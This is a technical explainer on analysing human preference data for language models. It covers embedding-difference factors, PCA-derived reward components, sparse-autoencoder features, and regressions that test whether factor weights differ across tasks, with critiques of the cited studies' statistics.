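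Held-out accuracy should be compared with baselines, such as the same language model choosing without any principles and a rule that always picks the longer response. A regression or a majority vote should combine the scores, so that a language model can't add its own preferences. Repeating the work with a model from another developer also helps. A reason that only one model proposes isn't necessarily wrong, but the other model should be able to score it roughly the same way.

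After merging, someone should read a sample of the original reasons in each category and write a definition that fits them. The annotator should use that definition to score new pairs of responses, reversing the order half the time.

To compare tasks, the analyst has to score every surviving reason in every task where it makes sense, including tasks for which the model never proposed it. If the model proposed warmth only for condolence notes, the annotator should still score it in coding answers. Otherwise the analyst will be comparing which reasons the model proposed for each task.

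## Extracting factors from response embeddings

When a language model proposes reasons for a preference, it tends to suggest qualities that sound plausible. Another approach is to turn each response into numbers, look for ways that paired responses regularly differ, and only then name those differences.

The numbers come from an embedding model, the same kind that analysts use to cluster prompts. Movva and colleagues used one from OpenAI that turns each response into 1,536 numbers. None of these numbers means much by itself, and a quality such as warmth is more likely to correspond to a direction than to a single number. If making responses warmer always moves their embeddings in about the same direction, an analyst can measure warmth by how far an embedding lies in that direction.

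### Why the analysis uses differences

An embedding largely reflects what a response is about, so two replies about building a website lie close together and far from any condolence note. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's removes most of what the responses share, such as their subject, and leaves their differences.

Subtraction also follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding e, written r = w·e. Then

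r_A − r_B = w·e_A − w·e_B = w·(e_A − e_B)

and only the difference between the embeddings affects the predicted choice. Movva and colleagues also tried giving a regression both embeddings in full, and it predicted choices less well than with the difference alone.

A list of 1,536 differences is no easier to interpret than a single score, so the analyst still has to find a few directions that people can understand.

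### Principal component analysis

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) build Decomposed Reward Models using embeddings from the last layers of a reward model or an ordinary language model. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and others by GPT models, they subtract the losing response's embedding from the winning one's to get a vector, z.

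Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then finds the direction that varies most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The directions are the solutions w of

Σw = λw, where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over all comparisons

Here λ is the variance of the differences along w. PCA doesn't show which end of a direction people prefer, so Luo and colleagues kept 50 components and added the reverse of each, making 100.

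The choices hardly affect these components. The entry in row i and column j of the outer product zzᵀ is z_i times z_j. If the winner and the loser swap places, both numbers change sign and their product stays the same. Σ would therefore be identical if every choice had been reversed or made at random. The components describe how responses differ, which makes them measurable preferences, but a component with a large variance may have nothing to do with what people like.

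Centring the data makes a small difference to this. Luo and colleagues assume that the differences between winner and loser average zero, and they ran PCA with the default settings of scikit-learn, a software library that subtracts the average first. But that average is the clearest evidence of which qualities affected the choices. Suppose the more accurate response always wins by one unit of accuracy, while the winner is three units longer in half the pairs and three units shorter in the rest. Before centring, the mean squared difference is 9 for length and 1 for accuracy. After centring, it is still 9 for length but 0 for accuracy, so PCA can't detect the only quality that affected the choices.

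Real preferences are weaker, so centring removes little. If the more accurate response wins 60% of the time, the average difference in accuracy is 0.2, and the variance falls only from 1 to 0.96. Analysts can avoid the problem by subtracting the embeddings in random order, as Movva and colleagues do.

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that PCA should find preference directions. They start from the usual training objective for a reward model, with a penalty of strength s on large weights, and replace the probability 1 − σ(x) with the approximation ½ + cx. With centred data this leads to

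cΣw = 2sw

which has the same form as the equation for a principal component. They describe c only as a constant, but its value is −¼, because σ(x) is about ½ + x/4 near zero. Since s is positive and Σ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is w = 0. Once the average difference is zero, this objective has no preferred direction left to learn. The components may still be useful, but this argument doesn't explain why.

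### Fitting weights to the components

People's choices come in at the next stage. To adapt the model to a new kind of preference, Luo and colleagues take a few comparisons that express it and give component i the weight

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σⱼ exp(−L_j)

L_i is the average loss when component i alone predicts the choices, so components that predict well get more weight. If preferred responses score one unit higher on a component than rejected ones, on average, its weight is e (about 2.7) times the weight of its reverse.

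Unlike a regression weight, each component's weight is calculated from its own predictions, without holding the other components constant, and all the weights must add up to one.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, whose categories include chat and safety, and on five categories of a test called RPR, including humour and scientific rigour. They set the weights using 15 comparisons per category for RewardBench and 5 per category for RPR. As a control, they replaced the components with random directions, which they drew in two ways. The table shows results for the better of the two.

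| Test | Base model | One trained direction | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | Gemma-2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR | Llama3-8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench | Llama3-8B | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The principal components did best every time. But on RPR with Gemma-2B, random directions achieved 13.4 of the 18.6 points of improvement. Much of the gain there came from seeing a few labelled examples of each category, which the single trained direction never got. With an ordinary language model as the base, the components reached 79.6% on RPR, the trained direction 74.6% and random directions only 63.0%. (The paper claims a 26% improvement over the trained direction in this case. Its own table gives about 7%, and 26% is the improvement over random directions.)

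Luo and colleagues also claim that the components are interpretable. One of Gemma-2B's components picked the right response in 96.4% of the humour comparisons. They chose it as the best of 100 on the test data, which would inflate its score. But with about 80 comparisons, the best of 100 useless components would be expected to reach only about 64%, so this one clearly has some connection with humour. It was also the joint best for user-friendliness, and the funnier responses may have been more informal or less technical, so the component could represent any mixture of these qualities. Luo and colleagues didn't examine the components one by one.

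The weights also differed between categories. Those for scientific rigour and storytelling correlated at −0.35, while those for storytelling and humour correlated at about 0.87. However, the RPR categories are qualities rather than tasks, and comparisons that reward rigour should produce different weights from comparisons that reward humour, so these differences are not evidence that people weigh the same quality differently in different tasks.

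### Sparse autoencoders

Every pair of responses has a value on each principal component, and one component can mix several qualities. People usually describe the difference between two texts by naming a few features, such as one text being more formal and having a list. Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that must represent each difference with only a few features.

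With x for the difference e_A − e_B, the network works as follows:

a = W_enc(x − b)

f = a, with all but the largest values set to zero

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The encoder W_enc turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 features, and the decoder W_dec approximates the original difference from the few features that remain. Training adjusts both matrices and b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. Training doesn't use people's choices, so even ties are useful.

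On average, 4 of the 32 features are active (nonzero) for each pair. The number can vary between pairs because, during training, the network keeps the largest values across a whole batch rather than the largest 4 for each pair. The training objective adds the reconstruction error using all 32 features to the error using only the first 8. This pushes the first 8 to capture broad differences and leaves finer ones to the rest.

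The usual design, which *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies to recommender systems, also sets negative values to zero. Movva and colleagues left that step out. In their version, a positive value means A has more of the feature, a negative value means B has more, and zero means the feature doesn't distinguish the two. With the usual design, zero could mean either that B has more or that the responses don't differ, and the network tended to learn every feature twice, once for each response.

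The researchers chose 32 features after trying between 16 and 128. Going from 32 to 128 lowered the share of features that were both distinct and reliably named from 39.3% to 29.2%, without improving predictions of people's choices. (In another test in the same paper, the share for 32 features was 56%.) The 128-feature network still produced more such features in total, with 72 in Community Alignment compared with 24 for the 32-feature network.

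This choice matters when comparing tasks. Training favors features that describe common differences, so if condolence notes make up 1% of the data, a difference that occurs only between condolence notes may not be captured by any of the 32 features. Using more features or an equal number of pairs from each task should help.

### One pair, step by step

A Community Alignment annotator asked for beginner-level help building a website from scratch. Response A began with the environmental impact of websites and advised choosing a host that uses renewable energy. Response B advised starting with the site's purpose and audience. The annotator chose B. The choice, the responses and the reported weights below are real, but the feature values are invented.

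The embedding model turns both responses into vectors, and the analyst subtracts response B's vector from response A's. This cancels most of the content about websites that the responses share. The encoder then gives the pair a value of +2.8 standard deviations on one feature, smaller values on three others, and zero on the remaining 28.

To name the first feature, Movva and colleagues drew five pairs from the top 5% of its values and asked GPT-5 what distinguished response A from response B in all of them. Suppose this pair was one of the five, along with a pair in which A recommended renting an outfit for a formal event because renting is eco-friendly. GPT-5 might answer "emphasizes environmental sustainability and eco-friendly options", which is the name this feature received. The researchers repeated this with different examples to get five candidate names for each feature.

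The next step tests each name on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. GPT-5-mini reads the name and marks +1 if it fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. A name's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values:

fidelity = corr(f_j, mark)

Movva and colleagues kept the name with the highest fidelity, and dropped the feature if even that correlation wasn't significant after a Bonferroni correction.

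Finally, a logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to people's choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j f_j + γℓ)

ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant and β_j is the factor weight. The analyst fits this separately for each feature, which holds length constant but none of the other features. Controlling for length is optional, and without it, features that resemble length come out as preferences too.

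The average weight on sustainability is −0.28 per standard deviation. If A and B are equally long and the feature's value is 2.8 standard deviations, A's log-odds are −0.28 × 2.8, or about −0.78, which gives A a 31% chance of winning. A value of 2.8 is realistic because the feature is active in 13% of pairs, and if all its active values were equally large, each would be 1/√0.13, or about 2.8, standard deviations from zero.

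To get a figure that is easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues refit the regression using only the sign of the feature. They then compare A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature with its win rate when B does. For sustainability, the difference is −34 percentage points, so the response that emphasizes sustainability more wins about 33% of the time and the other about 67%.

### How reliable the names are

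Fidelity allows a direct comparison with PCA, because Movva and colleagues applied the same naming and testing to 32 principal components and to the 32 highest-variance embedding dimensions. The table shows averages over seven datasets.

| Source of the 32 features | Features with a significant name | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 19.6 | 0.33 |
| Single embedding dimensions | 12.7 | 0.20 |
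| Principal components | 4.9 | 0.13 |

Part of the autoencoder's advantage may come from how the test selects pairs. It uses only pairs in which a feature is active, and for the autoencoder these pairs differ noticeably on the feature. A principal component is almost never exactly zero, so its 300 pairs include many with values too small for annotators to judge. Still, the gap is large, and analysts who want factors they can name have good reason to prefer the autoencoder.

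A name can pass the significance test and still describe its feature poorly. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and at that level the marks account for about 3% of the variance in the feature's values. A name of a few words, marked on a three-point scale, cannot fully capture a continuous feature.

For example, in the Reddit results, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. An analyst who read only the second name would conclude that Reddit users dislike explanations. The two features must differ in some way that their names don't describe. Movva and colleagues treat names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs from across a feature's range.

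They also repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model and with another random starting point. They matched each feature to the one with the most similar name in the other run, and they describe the matches as very similar. This is true of most of the examples they give, but one match pairs a refusal to give instructions for a harmful or rude act with the unrelated feature of brief responses that lack detail. The method finds a match for every feature, even when nothing similar exists, and they report no overall measure of similarity.

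### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues use AUC to measure how well a model predicts which response wins. AUC is the chance that the model gives A a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen comparison that A won than in a randomly chosen one that B won. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

The analysis covered seven datasets, but the main figures are averages over five. The features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data.

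| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |

On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, with 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A short list of named differences therefore predicts choices almost as well as a reward model on LMArena, but misses most of what makes choices predictable on HH-RLHF.

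The full embedding difference also did much worse than the reward model on HH-RLHF, so compressing it into 32 features isn't the main problem there. The embeddings may lack the relevant information. Or the reward model, which reads the prompt and the response together, may have learned to weigh the same quality differently from one prompt to the next, which a regression with fixed weights can't do. The second explanation would support weights that depend on the task, but these results can't distinguish it from the first.

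Many features that distinguish responses have no detectable relation to which response people prefer. Only 7 of the 22 named features predicted preferences on LMArena, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets, so smaller effects reach statistical significance there, and its higher count doesn't show that its annotators cared about more things.

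As another check, Movva and colleagues asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to judge the feature names. Movva's team took the ten strongest features from each of five datasets and kept the 47 that still predicted choices when all ten from a dataset were in the same regression. For each name, the outside researchers said whether its meaning was clear and whether it helped them understand what people prefer. Every name was clear to at least two of the three, and 41 of the 47 were helpful to at least two.

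Movva and colleagues rightly call this a basic "sniff test". The researchers saw only features that had already passed two statistical tests, and a feature's name can be clear and helpful without being right. The match with annotators' own written explanations is better evidence.

### What the features leave out

The weights are correlations, so the weight on sustainability may reflect how often responses about sustainability ignore the question. Movva and colleagues note that a model trained on these choices can learn the association whether or not it is causal. The features are therefore more useful for predicting the effects of training than for explaining what people care about.

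Embeddings are also unlikely to capture correctness. Two solutions to an equation that differ in one digit have nearly the same embedding, even if one is wrong. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers for this reason, and out of concern that correctness might decide most of those choices. Their analysis therefore leaves out tasks such as mathematics and coding, which should differ most from giving advice or writing a condolence note. To include these tasks, an analyst has to add a separate score for correctness by running the code or checking the answer.

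Because the analysis uses only the responses, it also misses qualities that depend on the prompt. Advice about renewable energy has the same embedding, and therefore the same value for the sustainability feature, whether the user asked about green technology or about websites, where the advice would be off-topic.

Adding the prompt to the embedding didn't solve this. The average AUC was 0.704 with the prompt and 0.703 without it, but the regression still used one fixed set of weights for every prompt.

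Movva and colleagues also used the features to compare datasets, fit weights for individual annotators and relabel training data. Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so to compare datasets they needed an LLM annotator to score the same named features in all of them.

### Features inside a reward model

Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a response. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines which features a reward model uses to score responses, and whether these are the ones its developers wanted. It includes a "jailbreak" response that someone wrote by hand after looking at the features that affected the score.

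*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so the score is a weighted sum of its features. GPT-4o named the features from texts that activated them. One feature activates on calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another on ethical themes such as privacy and respect.

Weights obtained in this way explain the reward model's scores. If the model relies too much on length, the weights will overstate how much people care about length. A difference between tasks could likewise come from what the model learned rather than from the people who made the choices.

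Internal activations may nevertheless contain information that ordinary text embeddings lack. *SparseRM* (2025) looked for the features of the language model Gemma-2-9b-it that best distinguish preferred from rejected answers in a test of truthfulness. One of the top ten responds to "WRONG, untrue remarks". An analyst could use such features in place of embeddings and fit their weights to people's choices, which might make it possible to study correctness in coding and mathematics. The analyst would first have to check that the feature responds to false statements, and not just to claims that something is false.

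## Testing whether factors count differently in different tasks

Once every response has scores on the same factors and every prompt has a task label, an analyst can test whether one set of weights fits all tasks. The regression for this splits each factor's weight into a shared part and a deviation for each task:

P(A preferred) = σ(Σₖ (b_k + s_k,t) d_k)

As before, d_k is how much more of factor k response A has than response B. The shared weight b_k is the same in every task, and the deviation s_k,t is the weight in task t minus the shared weight. If warmth has a shared weight of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.4 for condolence notes, its weight in condolence notes is 0.9.

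Setting every deviation to zero gives one shared model, which will be wrong wherever the weights differ between tasks. Fitting a separate model for each task can capture any difference between tasks, but each model's weights are noisier because they are estimated from that task's comparisons alone. The regression with both shared weights and deviations is a compromise. It usually penalizes large deviations, so the weights for a task with 50 comparisons stay close to the shared ones, while those for a task with 5,000 can differ more.

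The choices alone can't determine the shared weights b and the task deviations s separately, because adding 0.1 to a shared weight and subtracting 0.1 from all its deviations leaves every prediction the same. A penalty resolves this, as does requiring each factor's deviations to average zero. Some analysts instead measure the other tasks against one reference task. These methods give deviations of different sizes but the same difference between two tasks.

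### Warmth in two tasks

In an invented dataset, one response in every pair is one unit warmer than the other, and the two are otherwise equal. The warmer response wins 52% of 1,000 comparisons in one task and 68% of 1,000 in another. The weights are the log-odds of these win rates:

ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.08 and ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75

The difference is 0.67, and its standard error is

√(1 / (1000 × 0.52 × 0.48) + 1 / (1000 × 0.68 × 0.32)) = 0.09

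The difference is about seven times its standard error, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.86, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent. If the same people made many of them, the analyst needs standard errors that account for that, like those Chen and colleagues used for PRISM.

Held-out accuracy would not detect this difference. The shared model gives warmth a weight of 0.41 and always predicts that the warmer response will win, which is right in 60% of the comparisons. The separate models predict the same winners, so their accuracy is the same. Accuracy improves only when the new weights change the predicted winner. Log loss is a better measure here. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the response that won, and it falls from 0.673 with the shared model to 0.660 with separate ones.

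Another common mistake is to test each task separately and compare which results are significant. Suppose the warmer response wins 54% of 1,000 comparisons in one task and 52% of 1,000 in another. Only the first rate differs significantly from 50%. But the difference between the two rates is 0.08 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.09, so there is no good evidence that warmth matters more in the first task.

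Differences between tasks also take more data to detect than weights the tasks share. An analyst needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a shared weight of 0.2 at the 5% level, but about 3,100 in total to detect a difference of 0.2 between two equally large tasks.

### When one task has noisier choices

A weight in log-odds measures a factor's effect relative to everything else that influences the choice, including carelessness. In the invented dataset, raters in the first task may care about warmth as much as those in the second but choose at random in eight of nine comparisons. The warmer response would then still win 52% of the time.

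With only one factor, nobody can tell these explanations apart. With several, random choices pull all the weights in a task towards zero by roughly the same proportion, while a change in priorities alters their ratios. If conciseness and warmth have weights of 0.8 and 0.4 in one task and 0.4 and 0.2 in another, noise is enough to explain the difference. It can't explain a change from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.9. (A language model that scores one factor less accurately in some tasks could still distort the ratios.)

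### Thirty factors in eight tasks

An analyst who tests 30 factors in 8 tasks has 240 deviations to check. If the weights were identical in all tasks, about 12 of the 240 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. It would be easy to think of a reason for each of them, such as why humour might matter more in travel advice, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a difference is real.

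The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05 / 240, or about 0.0002, which corresponds to an estimate about 3.7 standard errors from zero. The difference in the warmth example would pass, but many smaller real differences would not. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i / 240, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. If 20 results qualify, the cut-off is about 0.004. This procedure is designed to keep false discoveries to 5% of the reported results on average, whereas Bonferroni is designed to limit the chance of any false discovery to 5%.

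Testing each factor once is often better still. The analyst fits the model with and without all the deviations for that factor, and doubles the improvement in log-likelihood. With eight tasks, the result must exceed 14.1 to be significant at the 5% level. This reduces 240 tests to 30, of which we would expect 1.5 to pass by chance. The analyst then looks at individual tasks only for the factors that pass.

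### The eight-domain study

Calderon and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to their eight datasets. Five come from Reddit and cover general questions, travel, food, legal problems, and book and film recommendations. A sixth has software questions from Stack Overflow. The other two are PKU, a safety dataset, and UltraFeedback, a general one.

In the six forum domains, the preferred answer had to have at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other answer. It also had to appear later in the thread, so that it couldn't win because of a head start. The two answers had to be similar in length, so a preference for longer or shorter answers can hardly be measured in these domains.

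Each domain has 800 comparisons. Calderon and colleagues used half of them to find factors, which they call concepts, and the other half to fit and test the regression. Gemini-1.5-Pro read the comparisons in batches of five and proposed ten concepts per batch that might explain the choices. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 624 concepts. They treated the 75 that came up in at least four domains as shared and the rest as domain-specific.

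Gemini then marked which response each concept favoured, with 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for neither. It marked each pair in both orders, and inconsistent answers counted as 0. Six people also marked a sample. The average agreement among them was low (a kappa of 0.27), and Gemini agreed with the majority about as well (0.33), so the marks are very noisy.

The regression chooses the weights that minimise

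Σ_t [ Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, (b + s_t)·xᵢ) + α Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, b·xᵢ) ] + λ_b ‖b‖₁ + λ_s Σ_t ‖s_t‖₁

where ℓ(y, z) = ln(1 + e^(−yz))

Here t is the domain, xᵢ is the list of marks for comparison i, yᵢ is 1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did, and ℓ is the log loss. The first sum inside the brackets is the loss when the model predicts with the domain's full weights, b + s_t. The second is α times the loss when it predicts with the shared weights alone. Calderon and colleagues set α to one eighth. The second sum pushes the shared weights to be useful by themselves, so that they can also make predictions in a new domain.

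The last two terms are penalties. ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the shared weights, and ‖s_t‖₁ is the same sum for one domain's deviations. They shrink a weight to exactly zero if it contributes little. Domain-specific concepts have no shared weight, so their entire weight is in s_t.

Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second kind of score, in which Gemini rated each response separately, from 1 to 7, on every concept. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaged over the eight domains.

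| Model | With marks of −1, 0 or 1 | With scores from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights and deviations | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| The same, without the second loss | 65.1% | 65.0% |
| A separate model for each domain | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| Shared concepts only, one set of weights | 62.3% | 63.6% |

The model with both parts did best with either kind of score. Separate models for each domain did worse, although they used the same concepts and could weight them freely. Each separate model had to learn weights for well over 100 concepts from only about 350 comparisons, so using what the domains have in common helped a lot.

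### What the 3.2 points consist of

With the marks, the model with both parts beat the shared model by 3.2 percentage points. This gain combines the effects of changed weights and additional factors, because the shared model used only the 75 shared concepts. The model with both parts also used the domain's own concepts, such as modifying a recipe, which Gemini proposed for food questions.

Fitting three models in order would separate them:

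1. shared concepts with one set of weights;
2. the same, plus each domain's own concepts;
3. the same, plus deviations for the shared concepts.

The improvement from the first model to the second comes from adding concepts, and the improvement from the second to the third comes from changing the weights. Calderon and colleagues report no result for the second model.

Even the contribution of the domain-specific concepts is hard to interpret, because they include fluency, evidence and safety, which could matter in any domain. These concepts count as domain-specific because Gemini proposed them in fewer than four domains, and the model sets them to zero in the others. Scoring fluency in all eight domains might show that it has the same weight in each.

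Counting the nonzero domain-specific weights doesn't help either, because the count depends heavily on the penalty λ_s. As Calderon and colleagues raised λ_s, the average number of nonzero domain-specific weights fell from 53 to 0, and the number of nonzero shared weights rose from 11 to 26. They report that the concepts with the largest weights stayed roughly the same.

When two concepts overlap, this kind of penalty also tends to keep one and drop the other. If the regression keeps clarity in one domain and directness in another, the voters may have wanted the same thing in both. This may also be why expertise and depth of knowledge got weight in the human data but accuracy and factuality didn't. Calderon and colleagues suggest another reason, that forum voters can recognise an answer that sounds expert but can't easily check whether it's correct.

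The results for individual domains are much less consistent than the average:

| Domain | Gain over the shared model, marks | Gain over the shared model, 1–7 scores |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Travel | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Food | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Legal | −0.3 | 3.8 |
| Books and films | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Software | 5.8 | −0.8 |
| PKU | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.5 | 4.4 |

(The right-hand column averages 2.1, whereas the previous table implies 2.4, because the paper gives two slightly different accuracies for the shared model.)

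The results for software, legal questions, and books and films differ greatly between the two kinds of score, but noise could easily explain this. If two models predict different winners in a fifth of comparisons, the gap between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 400 comparisons and 0.8 points with all 3,200. The average gain is therefore probably real, but there is too little data to show which domains need their own weights.

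GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, so that domain does not measure human preferences. Leaving it out of the average lowers the gain only slightly, to 3.0 points with the marks and 1.8 with the scores. The forum votes are a bigger problem, because they supply the labels for six of the eight domains. People who vote on legal questions may differ from people who vote on recipes, so the domains could differ even if the kind of question had no effect on anyone's preferences.

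Some indirect evidence supports this. Calderon and colleagues also explained the choices of automated judges, each of which judged all eight domains. For these judges, the gain over the shared model averaged only about half a point. The gain may be larger in the human data because each forum has its own voters. But people may also adapt to the subject more than these judges do.

### Keeping the factors fixed

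*EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks in online retail, comes closer to testing the weights alone. It scores responses on abilities such as following instructions, correctness, faithfulness to the input and language quality, then fits weights to combine the scores into a total that matches human preferences. With one set of weights for all tasks, the total matched human preferences in 85.2% of cases. Separate weights for each category of task raised this to 87.1%, and separate weights for each task raised it to 89.0%.

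Extra factors can't explain this 3.8-point gain, because the ability scores stay the same while the weights change. Using task-specific weights instead of one set for all tasks removed about a quarter of the remaining disagreements. Knowing only the category accounted for about half of that improvement.

The more specific versions also have more settings for how much tasks share. Global weights have none, category weights have one and task weights have two. These settings were chosen for the best agreement on the validation data, so if the reported agreement comes from the same data, it will slightly favour the more specific versions. The weights could also differ because the abilities are harder to score in some tasks. Even so, this is better evidence for task-dependent weights than the eight-domain study, at least within retail writing.

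### Jokes, informality and other reversals

An effect that changes direction between tasks is stronger evidence of a real difference than one that only changes size. Careless raters and noisy scores normally shrink a weight towards zero without reversing its sign, and a feature doesn't become unpopular merely because it occurs more often.

Movva and colleagues looked for such reversals by having a language model score the same 12 features in 10,000 comparisons from each of five datasets. They picked features general enough to apply to all five, left out any dataset in which a feature occurred in less than 5% of pairs, and held length constant. The table also includes a contrast on refusals, drawn from features they extracted from each dataset separately.

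| Feature | Helps a response win | Makes it more likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Joking instead of giving advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Informal, expressive tone | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing harmful requests | HH-RLHF | LMArena |

Some of these effects are large. An informal tone had the strongest negative effect of any feature tested in PRISM. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points, whereas on LMArena refusing was the biggest disadvantage.

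These results show that a single set of weights doesn't fit all five datasets. But the datasets differ in much more than their tasks. Movva and colleagues note that Reddit and LMArena tend to fall on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. The first two use votes from unpaid visitors on whatever they happen to be reading, while the other three use judgments from annotators whom researchers recruited. Someone who browses Reddit for fun may reward a joke that a paid annotator, trying to do the job properly, would mark down.

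The instructions also differ. HH-RLHF's annotators, unlike LMArena's visitors, were helping to train a harmless assistant, so they had a reason to favour responses that refused dangerous requests, regardless of what they would have liked to read.

The responses also come from different sources, since people wrote the Reddit comments and language models wrote the responses in the other four datasets. An LLM annotator can give the same score to a joke in a Reddit thread and a joke a chatbot makes to someone asking for help, even if one is funny and the other is irritating. Even PRISM and Community Alignment, which shared an instruction, differ in how the researchers generated the responses.

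More comparisons from the same datasets wouldn't solve this. Five datasets allow at most four independent contrasts, while the possible causes include the raters, their motives, the instructions, the source of the responses, the topics and the tasks. Several combinations of these causes would fit the reversals equally well in a regression.

A better approach is to look for reversals within one dataset. An analyst could estimate the effect of jokes separately for LMArena's creative writing, coding and advice prompts. The voters might still differ between categories, but the website, its four voting buttons, the instructions and the pool of models would be the same.

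### The same people in three kinds of conversation

PRISM offers a fairer comparison because the same pool of people rated responses from the same models in unguided conversations, conversations about their values and conversations about controversial topics. Participants held a median of six conversations each. Chen and colleagues tested whether the weights on text features varied with conversation type and prompt length.

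They adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen, and they report how far each weight in the two guided types differs from the weight in unguided conversations. Combining these differences with the average weights and the number of conversations of each type gives the following approximate weights, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature:

| Feature | Unguided | Values | Controversial |
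|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Lists and headings | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.7 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Caution phrases | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Length mattered about a third more in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, and relevance mattered about a third less. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers was 1.18 points smaller in controversial conversations. For lists and headings, and for caution phrases, the differences between conversation types could easily be due to chance. None of the clear effects changed direction, and length and relevance were the two strongest features in every type.

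Four of the ten differences between conversation types were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. Chen and colleagues also tested five interactions with prompt length. After a Bonferroni correction for all 15 tests, the differences for length and relevance in controversial conversations remain significant. The difference for refusals narrowly misses significance, and the higher weight on length in conversations about values is far from significant. Chen and colleagues added these tests after writing their analysis plan and describe them as exploratory.

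The weight on length rose while the weight on relevance fell, so the balance between the two seems to have changed. People may use more of the rating scale when a subject matters to them, but that would increase all the weights together.

The reason for the change is less clear, because a feature may measure something different in each type of conversation. Relevance here is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. For a practical question, a high score may mean that the response addresses the problem, but for a question about abortion it may only mean that the response repeats the vocabulary of the debate. Similarly, the phrase "As an AI language model" may introduce a refusal to help in an unguided conversation and a balanced summary in a controversial one. Participants could therefore react differently to the phrase even if they view refusals the same way in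 both types of conversation.

Prompt length had a clearer effect on the weight of response length. For each additional standard deviation of prompt length, the weight on response length was 1.38 points higher (standard error 0.18). People who write long prompts may have more complicated requests and want fuller answers. If so, part of the apparent difference between tasks may come from how much people ask for, and an analyst should include prompt length in the regression before interpreting the task deviations.

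The three types also explain only a small part of how weights vary between conversations. In a separate model, Chen and colleagues let the weight on length differ between people and between conversations. The average weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation between conversations was 0.17, or about 4 rating points. The differences between the three types in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so they account for roughly 3% of the variance between conversations.

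The weight of relevance depended even more clearly on context, with a standard deviation of 0.156 between conversations and only 0.002 between people. Participants seem to have agreed on how much relevance matters in general, but its importance changed from one request to another. A more detailed task label might explain some of this variation. Some could instead come from unmeasured qualities of the responses or from nonlinear effects, since the model includes only linear effects for each feature.

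### Task-specific preferences or a few general ones?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that preferences depend strongly on the task. On this view, people may want brevity and coverage in a summary, elaboration and style in creative writing, and accuracy and clarity in a factual answer, so a single reward for all three tasks suits none of them well. These examples are plausible, but Gârbacea doesn't test them. Another example contrasts an engineer debugging production code with a student learning to program, who differ in expertise as well as task.

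The opposing view is that a short list of qualities explains most preferences everywhere. The shared weights of Calderon and colleagues support it. When they trained the model on seven domains and used only the shared weights to predict choices in the eighth, accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 65.5% when the model had also trained on that domain. The shared weights therefore kept about 83% of the improvement over a coin toss. This is stronger evidence than the 21 categories that Vodrahalli and colleagues extracted from LMArena, because the coverage of those categories doesn't show how well they predict preferences.

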